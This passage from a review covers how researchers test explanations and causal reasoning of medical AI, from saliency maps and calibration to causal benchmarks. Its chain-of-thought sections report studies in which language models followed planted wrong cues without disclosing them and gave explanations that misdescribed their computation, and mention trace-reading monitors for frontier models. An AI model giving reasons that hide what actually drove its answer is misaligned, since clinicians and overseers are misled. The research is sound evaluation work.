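Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven kinds of saliency map on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They hid 5% of the image at a time on 116 test scans, and repeated the test with four ways of hiding a patch. The table gives the areas for a random order and for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout. Grad-CAM weights a network's internal features by how much they influence a particular output. Gradient Attention Rollout combines such influences with the weights the network uses to pass information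 between patches.

| How the researchers hid patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding them from the network's calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Filling them with the scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Filling them with extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Filling them with extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |

Both methods did much better than chance in the first row but hardly better in the last, where the confidence intervals overlap. The maps and the model were the same in both cases, so a hospital that ran only the last version might wrongly conclude that the maps were worthless.

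These results also show that one cannot judge faithfulness by eye. On a malignant scan from Poolpol and colleagues, all the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse. A radiologist might well have preferred a sharper map, yet Grad-CAM was among the best in the tests.

The model was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that an explanation should be faithful to a weak model as well as a strong one, but they accept that the methods may rank differently on better models. A good result also doesn't show that the model uses medically sensible evidence. A map that highlights surgical ink would do very well if hiding the ink made the model's confidence drop sharply.

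The test would need some changes for the pituitary system. Hiding the sella would obviously remove its outline, so researchers would learn little about the map. They could instead hide the surrounding landmarks and measure how far the outline moves.

### Unnatural images

The main objection to removal tests is that they create images unlike any the model has processed before. A black square on a scan might reduce the model's confidence because it is unfamiliar, not because it covers something important. The results for random orders in the table support this objection. Extreme black squares in random places reduced the area to 0.355, compared with 0.512 when the researchers excluded the same share of patches from the calculation. The squares apparently disrupted the model so much, wherever they were, that the order hardly mattered.

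Researchers address this problem in several ways. One is to exclude patches inside the network, as in the first row, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the most principled method. It suits vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate patches, but not every surgical model is a vision transformer. Another is to fill the gap with plausible image content. Hooker and colleagues instead retrained the model on images with the marked regions removed, so that gaps were no longer unfamiliar. In this test, several explanation methods performed close to random. However, the retrained model is not the one the clinician uses, and it may have learned to rely on other regions.

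None of these replies is fully satisfactory, so it seems best to run the test with more than one way of hiding patches. If a map does better than a random order under all of them, the result probably doesn't depend on how strange the images look.

### Randomising the model's weights

Some saliency maps look convincing because they trace the edges of objects, which are in the image whatever the model computes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check, in which they replaced a trained network's weights (its numerical settings) with random values and drew the map again. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so the new map should look very different from the original.

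*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the check to a new kind of image model, describes the procedure. Researchers randomise the deepest layer first, then work back towards the layers nearest the image, and draw a new map at each stage. They rank the regions of each map by importance and calculate the rank correlation with the original:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of regions and d is the change in a region's rank. Suppose a map ranks four regions 1, 2, 3, 4. If the ranks after randomisation are 1, 2, 4, 3, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, so the map has barely changed and the method fails the test. If they are 3, 1, 4, 2, then Σd² is 10 and ρ is 0, which is the desired result.

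In a second version of the check, researchers train the network on shuffled labels, so it can't learn the real relation between images and diagnoses, and again see whether the map changes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics of such methods, the best-known finding is that guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed the weight test. In 2021, Holzinger listed both among the methods for explaining networks in medicine.

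According to the same review, passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. A program that drew a new random map each time would pass. Failures also need careful interpretation. On a scan with a large black background, for instance, almost any map will rank the background last both before and after randomisation, which raises the correlation. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only the patches that contain tissue. They can also combine the check with a removal test, which the random program would fail.

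### Planting a cue in a clinical question

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, often as step-by-step reasoning that researchers call a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that involved such reasoning. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 made central claims that depended on the reasoning accurately describing a model's computation.

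A correct answer doesn't establish that a model's explanation matches its computation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers grade such reasoning, because a model can give a complete and correct answer that its stated reasons did not cause.

The usual test is to plant a cue. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence such as "A senior colleague thinks the answer is B", where B is wrong. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the colleague:

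disclosure rate = explanations that mention the cue / answers that switched to the cue

If a model switches its answer on 70 of 100 questions and mentions the cue in 14 of the 70 explanations, its disclosure rate is 14/70, or 20%. The other 56 explanations give medical reasons for an answer the model would not have given without the cue. In a test outside medicine that Barez and colleagues cite, the rates were about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025.

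Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. When the researchers added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases, which would have given a reader a chance to notice, but its answers were no safer because it still followed the hint 80% of the time. The researchers searched for mentions with fixed text patterns, which could have missed subtle ones.

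Patient records can contain cues similar to the artificial hints in exam questions, such as a mistaken diagnosis copied from note to note until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) therefore compared two kinds of cue on 8,627 medical questions: an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. All three models tested chose the wrong answer more often after the bare assertion. GPT-5.4, for example, chose it 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the invented claim.

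For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model's visible response mentioned the cue. The table shows how many responses did not mention it, and how many of those gave the planted answer.

| Model | Silent about the assertion | Of these, gave the planted answer | Silent about the false evidence | Of these, gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 73% | 88% | 10% | 9% |
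| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 72% | 54% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 61% | 52% | 2% |

Multiplying the first two figures for GPT-5.4 gives 53%, so more than half of its responses to the bare assertion gave the planted answer without mentioning the cue. A few of these answers might have been wrong even without the cue. After false evidence, a response that didn't mention the cue usually meant that the model had not adopted the planted answer. A clinician who reads only the response can't tell which of these situations applies.

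The two open models also write out their reasoning in a separate trace before the response. Across both cues, these traces left out the cue only 2% to 19% of the time. Linzmayer and Elhadad then had another language model look for answers that a cue had influenced, with a threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of unaffected answers. It caught 78% of the influenced answers from the best trace but at most 32% from any response. The 78% is probably too high, since the researchers wrote that model's instructions after studying the same data, and without those instructions it caught 46%.

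Hospitals often can't read the trace because the companies that sell the most capable models withhold it. But Linzmayer and Elhadad note that OpenAI's own August 2026 plan for containing its next frontier model relies on monitors that read the trace.

### Leaving out a cue and hiding it

Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) object that these tests treat an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A network performs a huge number of calculations, so any short text leaves most of them out. An explanation that omits the cue may still correctly describe other reasons that influenced the answer.

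They reproduced the usual result on general-knowledge and science questions, mostly with small models, and found that at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the planted-cue test. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, since a changed answer would show that the reasoning had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of the cases in many of their comparisons, and in up to 60% in one.

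They also asked for many explanations of the same answer and estimated how often at least one in k would mention the cue. With n explanations, of which c mention it, the probability is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k explanations from n. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts, though the others stayed below 50%. When the cue was hidden in the question's formatting or data labels, more attempts made little difference.

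This is good evidence that an explanation can omit a cue and still be faithful. It is less reassuring for a clinician, who normally reads only one explanation. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it, but a clinician who read only one would still miss it 87% of the time.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found further support for the objection. They took 40 reasoning traces from the small DeepSeek model that had led to the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. The planted answer became more likely as they included more of the trace, so the reasoning carried the cue's influence. The planted answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through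 the trace when the cue was false evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The later rise may partly reflect models' tendency to settle on an answer late, which the researchers couldn't rule out because they had no matching traces from unaffected answers.

So the reasoning in these cases did contribute to the answers. But if a model recommends an operation because of a diagnosis that someone copied into the notes by mistake, the surgeon needs to know about that diagnosis. An explanation that omits it fails the completeness condition, regardless of what else it includes. Barez and colleagues accept that planted-cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

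A planted cue also can't reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. Barez and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near those two. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Finding this mismatch required access to the network's internals, which hospitals don't have for commercial models.

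### Removing or altering the stated reasons

Researchers can also test written reasoning much as they test saliency maps, by removing what the model cites. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to support every step of its reasoning with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. On average across all questions, removing the quoted passage changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

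This doesn't mean that 90% of the reasons were false. If a patient has four signs of appendicitis, a surgeon who knew of only three would probably make the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound, because it misses the combined effect of several steps. They also acknowledge that a blacked-out passage is an unnatural input and could itself affect the answer. They cite earlier work that found little sign of this but don't rule it out.

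Their figures don't support their stronger claim that removals improved the models' answers more often than they harmed them, and so suggest that the reasons were added afterwards. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models. They compared the share of wrong answers that a removal corrected with the share of right answers that it spoiled, but there were far more right answers to spoil. For GPT-5, which started with 92 right answers, the figures imply that an average removal spoiled about five and corrected about three. A model is also likely to be less sure of its wrong answers, so almost any disturbance might change them.

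Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the medical facts instead of removing them. In one case, they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic". The new reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and the answer stayed the same. In 72.9% of such edits across 11 open models, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the change.

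The unchanged answers were usually not mistakes. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5% of them there was neither a unanimous nor a clear case for a different answer. A model might therefore have considered the new fact, found that it made no difference and left it out. Xu and colleagues recognise this possibility, but point out that the typical model's accuracy barely changed when they damaged its reasoning or asked it to answer without any.

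They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, which means the reasoning misdescribes what drove the answer. A clinician could still use decorative reasoning to check an answer against the patient's notes, but not to retrace how the model reached it. The 72.9% may not apply to the most capable models. Xu and colleagues could not calculate the figure for the three commercial models they tested because they had not stored those models' reasoning.

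*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) raises another weakness of tests that alter the reasoning, in medical models that handle both images and text. If researchers insert altered reasoning and the answer changes, the model may have followed the text it was given, so the change alone does not show that the model normally relies on its own reasoning.

### Checking a certainty score against accuracy

The certainty displays that neurosurgeons preferred in the pituitary survey need a different test. A certainty score shows the network's own output and does not describe how the network reached it, so it can hardly misrepresent the network's computation. The risk is that the score is badly wrong about the patient.

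The score that Khan and colleagues describe is an average over a structure's pixels, so it can hide an uncertain edge. Suppose a system outlines every pixel that it considers more than 50% likely to be sella. In one outline, all the pixels are at 92%. In another, nine tenths are at 96% and the rest are at 52%, and those less certain pixels lie next to a carotid, where an error would be most dangerous. Both outlines would display "Sella: 92%", but a certainty map would show the difference. Neither the score nor the map would show a part of the sella that the system had failed to outline.

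The probabilities reflect how ambiguous a scene is to the model, not how familiar it is. Unfamiliar scar tissue that looks like the bone over the sella could therefore also get a high probability, because nothing else in the model's training fits better. A scene similarity score is meant to measure familiarity. High certainty combined with low similarity could be a useful warning, but researchers would first have to show that the system makes more errors on scenes with low similarity.

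To check whether certainty scores mean what they appear to mean, researchers can group past outlines by score and count how many were correct. A score is well calibrated if about 90% of the outlines that score 90% are correct. A common summary is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (share of outlines in the group × gap between average score and share correct)

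| Invented data | Outlines | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High certainty | 100 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Lower certainty | 100 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points, and the system is overconfident in both groups.

The result depends heavily on what counts as correct. If researchers count pixels, a score of 92% could be perfectly calibrated with 92% of the outlined pixels on the sella and the other 8% on a carotid. A surgeon would find it more useful to count an outline as correct only if it stays clear of the arteries. The survey's scores can't be used to examine this because they were made up for illustration.

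A low calibration error alone does not make a confidence score useful. A system that displayed 80% every time and was right 80% of the time would have no calibration error, but its score would not help a surgeon tell a good outline from a bad one. Calibration can also be good on average but poor in scenes with heavy bleeding or unusual anatomy, so researchers should report it separately for those scenes and for each hospital. The neurosurgeon who asked whether 75% was certain enough to drill next to a carotid would need to know how often earlier outlines with that score had overlapped the artery.

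## Tests of whether a machine reasons causally

An explanation can match a machine's computation perfectly and still show only that the machine relied on an association, as with the melanoma model that reacted to surgical ink. Researchers test whether a machine can tell associations from effects by giving it problems in which they have set the causes themselves, so they know the right answers. Most of these problems are written questions for language models, so they apply only indirectly to the vision models that surgeons use during operations.

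### How researchers build a test question

The invented records of 1,000 surgical patients from the background section could serve as a test item. A designer would work in five steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here severity affects both the choice of treatment and the risk of a complication, and treatment affects the risk of a complication.
2. Set the probabilities, which here are the share of severe cases, how often surgeons treat each group, and the four complication rates.
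3. Calculate the true answer to a question at each of Pearl's levels.
4. Put the graph, the numbers and the questions into words, usually with a template.
5. Score the machine's answers separately for each level.

| Level | Question | Right answer | A revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How does the complication rate of treated patients compare with that of untreated ones? | 9 points higher (25% against 16%) | 7.5 points lower, which is the effect of treating everyone |
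| Intervention | How would the rate change if surgeons treated everyone instead of nobody? | 7.5 points lower (17.5% against 25%) | 9 points higher, which is the association |
| Counterfactual | An untreated patient with severe disease had a complication. If treatment never causes one, how likely is it that treatment would have prevented this one? | 25% | 70%, which is the share of treated severe patients without a complication |

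A machine that answers "9 points higher" to the second question has mistaken the association for the effect, and a surgeon who believed it would withhold a treatment that works. The 70% in the last row is a subtler mistake, because it doesn't account for this patient's complication, which makes it more likely that the patient would have had it anyway. Yes-or-no questions reveal less than these numerical ones, because a machine can guess the right answer half the time.

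A question can test reasoning at one level only if a calculation from a lower level gives a different answer. If surgeons had chosen whom to treat by tossing a coin, the raw comparison would also give the right effect. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a lower-level calculation gave the right answer to 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions that their program first generated. To check an intervention question, they delete the arrows that leave the treatment in the causal diagram. If nothing then connects treatment and outcome, the question is too easy. In the surgical example, severity still connects them, so the question passes.

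### The first benchmarks

CLadder, published in 2023, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions across the three levels. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each example as a causal graph, a query, a program that calculates the answer and a template that puts the problem into English. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 62% and the first LLaMA model 44%.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder measures formal reasoning in a closed setting, where the question supplies the graph and the numbers. A surgeon's problem is harder because someone must first notice that the records leave out a factor such as frailty. Dai and colleagues add that some CLadder questions are ambiguous or omit a condition needed to solve them, so even a perfect reasoner might not score 100%.

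Corr2Cause tests whether a language model can infer causes from correlations alone. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) list all the correlations among two to six variables, assume there are no hidden variables, and propose a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations. For example, if A and C are independent but each correlates with B, then A must cause B. If A and C correlate but become independent once B is known, "A causes B" is invalid because B might cause A instead.

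Only 18.57% of the 207,972 items are valid, and a program that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time on the test set. The main score is therefore F1, which combines the share of "valid" verdicts that are correct with the share of valid claims that the model identifies. GPT-4 scored 29.08 and random guessing scored 20.38. After training on the task, the best model scored 94.74. Its score fell to 67.87 when the researchers renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X, and to 55.45 when they reworded the claims, so it had apparently learned a good deal about the wording of the questions.

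Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, later improved the results of five models by taking them through a standard causal discovery algorithm, one subquestion at a time. Following a method that people supply is a weaker ability than choosing the right method unaided.

### Scores of newer models

Dai and colleagues' test set covers 18 types of question, six at each level. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, answered 100 questions of each type. It got 53% of the association questions right, 46% of the intervention questions and 39% of the counterfactual questions.

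Calculation errors probably account for some of the apparently steady decline with causal difficulty. The same model scored 58% on average treatment effects and only 39% on simple observed differences, which require no causal reasoning but can require a long calculation across the graph. To tell whether the model confuses association with effect, one would have to count how many of its wrong answers equal the association, as in the surgical table.

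*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) removes much of the arithmetic by letting models write and run code. Each problem has an invented story and a data table generated from a hidden causal model. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability, which nobody measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. Some questions cannot be answered from the available information, and the model being tested earns the mark for those only by declining to answer.

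The table shows results for five of the 12 models. The first two columns give pass rates averaged over three runs, covering both yes-or-no questions and decisions about whether to answer at all. The last column gives the share of 97 fixed questions on the hard exam that a model got right in all three runs.

| | Realistic exam | Hard exam | Hard exam, right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
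| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% | 57.7% |

Safety refusals lowered Claude's score on the realistic exam. For the hard exam, the researchers removed scenes that triggered refusals. Each run of the realistic exam also has only about 34 questions, so one question changes the pass rate by about three percentage points.

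All the models worked out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was claiming they could calculate an effect when the graph didn't support it, usually because of an "instrument". An instrument is something that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment, like the subsidy in the story. It helps to estimate effects, but without further assumptions it isn't enough to calculate the average effect on everyone. Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

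This error would matter in a hospital. If surgeons had withheld a treatment from frail patients and nobody had recorded frailty, the records often couldn't show whether the treatment helped. The models were also overconfident in their numbers. The ranges they gave were meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time but did so less often, and three quarters of the misses were ranges centred near the truth but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra came only fourth overall on the hard exam because of this overconfidence.

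These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 62% on CLadder because the tests differ too much. The overall figures also combine results from Pearl's three levels, so they don't show which kind of causal question the models get wrong most often.

### Medical benchmarks

Medical tests are smaller and usually leave out the numbers. For *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025), Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues wrote 99 questions about eight common blood tests, 33 at each level. For example, they asked whether smoking is associated with higher HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) in older women, what would happen to a patient's HbA1c if she quit, and whether it would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked. Four medically trained raters judged the answers of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and the small Llama 3.2.

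A majority of raters accepted 45 of the two models' 66 association answers, 60 of their 66 intervention answers and 54 of their 66 counterfactual answers. Association had the fewest accepted answers, though one would expect it to be the easiest level if the questions mainly measured causal reasoning. The models probably answered from general medical knowledge, since the questions gave them no data to calculate from. To the question about never having smoked, o1 replied that the outcome would be altered because smoking is a known risk factor. That reason applies to smokers in general and can't establish what would have happened to this patient.

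The paper's summary is also inconsistent with its detailed results. According to the summary, both models did worst on counterfactuals, but o1's accuracy measure was 0.84 for counterfactuals, the same as for interventions and higher than the 0.75 for association.

Newer tests are designed more carefully. *METER* (2026) uses questions at three levels about the same text, so differences in score between levels are less likely to come from differences in topic. In its example about the heart, the model must reason that opening a blocked artery clears the obstruction and so restores blood flow. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) separately tests whether a model knows that certain study designs can't support causal claims and whether it applies this when judging a particular claim. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) mixes valid causal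 claims with invalid ones that contain traps such as confounding, so a model can't do well by rejecting every claim.

*MedEinst* (2026) presents pairs of cases with identical symptoms but one difference in the patient's history, such as a previous deep vein clot instead of a previous collapsed lung. A model that gives both patients the same diagnosis has probably matched the symptoms to a typical case and ignored the history. *MedEinst* calls the change counterfactual, but a model could diagnose both cases correctly by association alone, because patients who have had one clot are more likely to have another.

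### Memorised facts that pass for causal reasoning

A language model that has often read that smoking causes cancer can answer a causal question about smoking without reasoning causally. The surgical example has the same weakness because it calls the treatment "preventive", and a machine could infer from that word that the treatment lowers the complication rate.

One can control for this in two ways. The first is to replace the name with an invented or neutral one, such as "X". The second is to keep the familiar name but reverse the relation in the data. Suppose the treatment raises the complication rate from 30% to 40% in severe disease and from 5% to 10% in mild disease, and surgeons give it to 20% of severe and 80% of mild cases. Treated patients then have fewer complications in the raw records (16% against 25%), although treating everyone would raise the rate from 17.5% to 25%. Three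 machines would answer the question "does the treatment raise or lower the complication rate?" as follows:

| How the machine answers | "Preventive treatment" | "X" | "Preventive treatment", relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the effect | Lowers (right) | Lowers (right) | Raises (right) |
| Takes association for effect | Raises (wrong) | Raises (wrong) | Lowers (wrong) |
| Relies on the name | Lowers (right) | Has to guess | Lowers (wrong) |

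Yu and Zhou applied the first control to CLadder by replacing names such as "smoking" with placeholders and leaving the numbers and causal structure unchanged. The average accuracy of five small models changed as follows:

| | Real names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |

The drop on intervention questions is good evidence that familiar names helped the models. The drop was larger for topics with well-known causal facts, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points), and close to zero for questions that already used made-up words. Nine larger open models, with 70 to 671 billion parameters, lost 6.7 points on average.

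Yu and Zhou also argue that the steady association score shows that placeholders don't make questions harder in general. This is less convincing, because the models were only guessing on the association questions, so their scores had almost no room to fall. In the main tests, the models also had to answer immediately, without writing out a calculation. The results therefore suggest that quick answers depend on familiar names, but they don't show how well a current model would do if it could reason at length or use code.

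The researchers found larger drops on two other benchmarks, but there they replaced every noun in questions about everyday situations. Even a good reasoner can't tell from "X1 fell on the X2" whether anything broke.

Leban and colleagues reduce the problem of memorisation by generating new stories and data. Their results stayed stable when they changed the stories and variable names in matched problems. Reversing known causal relations would be a stricter control, but a clinical system that accepted the reversals without comment would be worrying. If a hospital's records seemed to show that smoking protects patients, a good system should calculate correctly and also warn that something is probably wrong with the data.

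### Ranking diseases by the symptoms a cure would remove

*Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) tested whether causal reasoning makes diagnosis more accurate. Conventional diagnostic programs rank diseases by their probability given the patient's symptoms and history. Richens and colleagues object that a patient may well have a disease that isn't causing the symptoms. For example, an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue has a fairly high chance of emphysema, but angina better explains these symptoms.

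Their main alternative ranks each disease by its "expected disablement", the number of present symptoms that one would expect to disappear if a doctor cured that disease and changed nothing else. With invented numbers for the smoker, the calculation could look like this:

| | Probability of having it | Symptoms a cure would remove, if present | Expected disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 80% | 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |
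| Angina | 50% | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

The associative program ranks emphysema first, while the counterfactual one ranks angina first. A second measure, "expected sufficiency", counts the symptoms that would remain if every other possible cause were absent. Both measures score a disease zero if it can't cause any of the patient's symptoms, and favour a disease that explains several symptoms.

Calculating these numbers requires a causal model. Richens and colleagues used a network in which risk factors lead to diseases and diseases lead to symptoms. Each disease has some chance of producing each symptom, and a symptom appears if any one cause produces it. The network also assumes that a disease never prevents a symptom. This assumption, like the one in the background example that treatment never causes a complication, is needed because the data would otherwise allow a range of answers.

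On 1,671 written cases, 44 doctors were right 71.40% of the time on average. The associative algorithm scored 72.52%, which put it in the top 48% of the doctors, and the counterfactual algorithm scored 77.26%, which put it in the top 25%. Both algorithms used the same disease model, so the improvement of nearly five percentage points came only from replacing associative reasoning with counterfactual reasoning.

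The counterfactual algorithm ranked the true disease higher in 412 cases, lower in 31 and the same in the other 1,228 (73%), according to the corrected table in Richens, Lee and Johri's *Author Correction* (2021). It did better in 33% of cases of very rare diseases but 15% of cases of very common ones. The correction also discloses that all three authors worked for Babylon Health, although the original paper had declared no competing interests.

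This is some of the best evidence that counterfactual reasoning can improve a medical output, but the cases were written descriptions rather than patients, and none of the comparisons involved surgery. The experiment also shows only that a program can use causal knowledge. The program didn't have to discover which diseases cause which symptoms, whereas a deep network trained on raw records would.

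### A theorem about systems that adapt to change

A network might learn causal relationships without anyone building them in. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent (any system that makes decisions to achieve a goal) must learn a causal model if it makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes to its environment. It has learned the model in the sense that one can reconstruct from its decisions the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects its success.

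The proof looks for the point at which a change in the environment makes the agent switch its decision. Suppose a warning system loses one point for a false alarm and four for a missed bleed, so it should warn whenever the probability of bleeding exceeds 20%. In a simulator, researchers raise every patient's blood pressure, but also prevent bleeding in a fraction of the patients. They tell the system the fraction but not which patients. If the system switches from warning to silence when the fraction reaches one half, then

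0.5 × P(bleeding | do(high blood pressure)) = 20%

and the probability of bleeding after the intervention is 40%. The researchers have obtained an answer to an intervention question from the system's decisions alone.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the environment that determines its success. Diagnosis satisfies this, but choosing a treatment for a patient does not.
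- The best decision depends on the environment. An agent that should always do the same thing has nothing to learn.
- The agent adapts to all mixtures of "local" changes, which set or shift a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. These include changes to relevant variables that the agent can't observe.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, for example one in which a cause alters how much an outcome varies but never its average.

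One can recover an approximate causal model even if the agent's results are always close to the best possible rather than perfect, although the model may omit weak causes. When the shortfall is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an accurate enough causal model lets an agent adapt well. The first assumption, that decisions don't affect the environment, excludes much of surgery, but *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the work to decisions that do.

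The theorem doesn't establish that any existing medical system has learned causes. A model that performs well in three hospitals has been exposed to only a tiny part of the required set of changes. The theorem is more useful for showing that a system has a weakness. If a system meets the other assumptions but lacks an accurate causal model, at least one change in the set would make it perform badly, so developers have good reason to look for that change before a surgeon encounters it.

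### Changing the image or the setting

The written benchmarks can't test a surgical vision model that outlines the sella, because it doesn't answer questions in words. If a hospital added a language interface that scored well on CausalDS, the score wouldn't show that the outlines were based on causal reasoning, because a separate network that relies on shortcuts might still produce them.

For such a model, reasoning from the right causes mostly means basing the outline on how the anatomy affects the pixels in the picture, rather than on how the light or the instruments affect them. This is simpler than estimating the effects of treatment. Researchers can test it by changing the anatomy, the light or the instruments one at a time and seeing what happens to the outline.

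*Causality in Explainable AI*, an article by CHAI, a British research group on causality in healthcare, describes a model that correctly labelled two brain scans as showing a tumour. A method called ReX, which looks for a part of the image sufficient to produce the model's output, highlighted the tumour in one scan but the patient's eyeball in the other. The eyeball caused the model's answer but did not cause the tumour. Developers responded to this common fault by digitally removing eyes and skulls from scans before training.

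The following tests would suit the pituitary system:

| Change | What should happen to the outline | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole picture to one side | It moves by the same amount | The model relies on the sella usually being in the centre |
| Move or remove an instrument | It stays in place | The model relies on where surgeons usually point instruments |
| Change the brightness, colour or camera | It stays in place | The model relies on one hospital's equipment |
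| Move the sella itself, in a physical model of the skull | It moves with the sella | The model relies on the surroundings |

Researchers need tests where the outline should move as well as tests where it should stay, because a useless model that always drew the same shape in the middle of the screen would pass the second and third tests perfectly.

Digital edits are easy to make, but they can produce unnatural images, as the removal tests of saliency maps can. An edited picture might show an instrument in a new place with its shadow still in the old one. Changing the physical scene avoids this problem. A researcher can record a model skull, dim the light or move the suction tube, and then record the same view again.

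Testing in a new hospital is also necessary, but the results are harder to interpret because the camera, the surgeons and the patients all change together. A drop in accuracy shows that at least one of these changes matters, but not which. Some of the differences also don't fit the theorem. Richens and Everitt note that a change in how people select cases isn't naturally an intervention. An example would be a hospital that operates on more patients with scarring from earlier surgery.

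Passing all these tests would show only that a vision model's outline follows the visible anatomy. A system that advises the surgeon where to drill also has to predict what the drilling will do. Researchers could test this by recording the system's prediction, drilling in a simulator or on a physical model, and comparing the result with the prediction.

Researchers can also use a simulator to check counterfactual answers about individual cases. This is impossible with patients, as *Better Think Thrice* (2026) points out. In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment before an artery was cut, keep everything else the same, and repeat the operation with a different movement. The answer applies to a real patient only as far as the simulator reproduces how real tissue behaves.

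## Operating-room use, incident reports and the records needed to reconstruct a decision

A real operation, unlike a simulated one, can't be repeated with one thing changed. At most, investigators can rerun the machine's part of it, and only if somebody kept the data. Khan and colleagues kept much of that data when they first used their pituitary system on patients in London. In the United States, regulators have received at least 100 reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery since its maker added AI, but those reports don't show whether the AI harmed anyone.

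### AI outlines during pituitary operations

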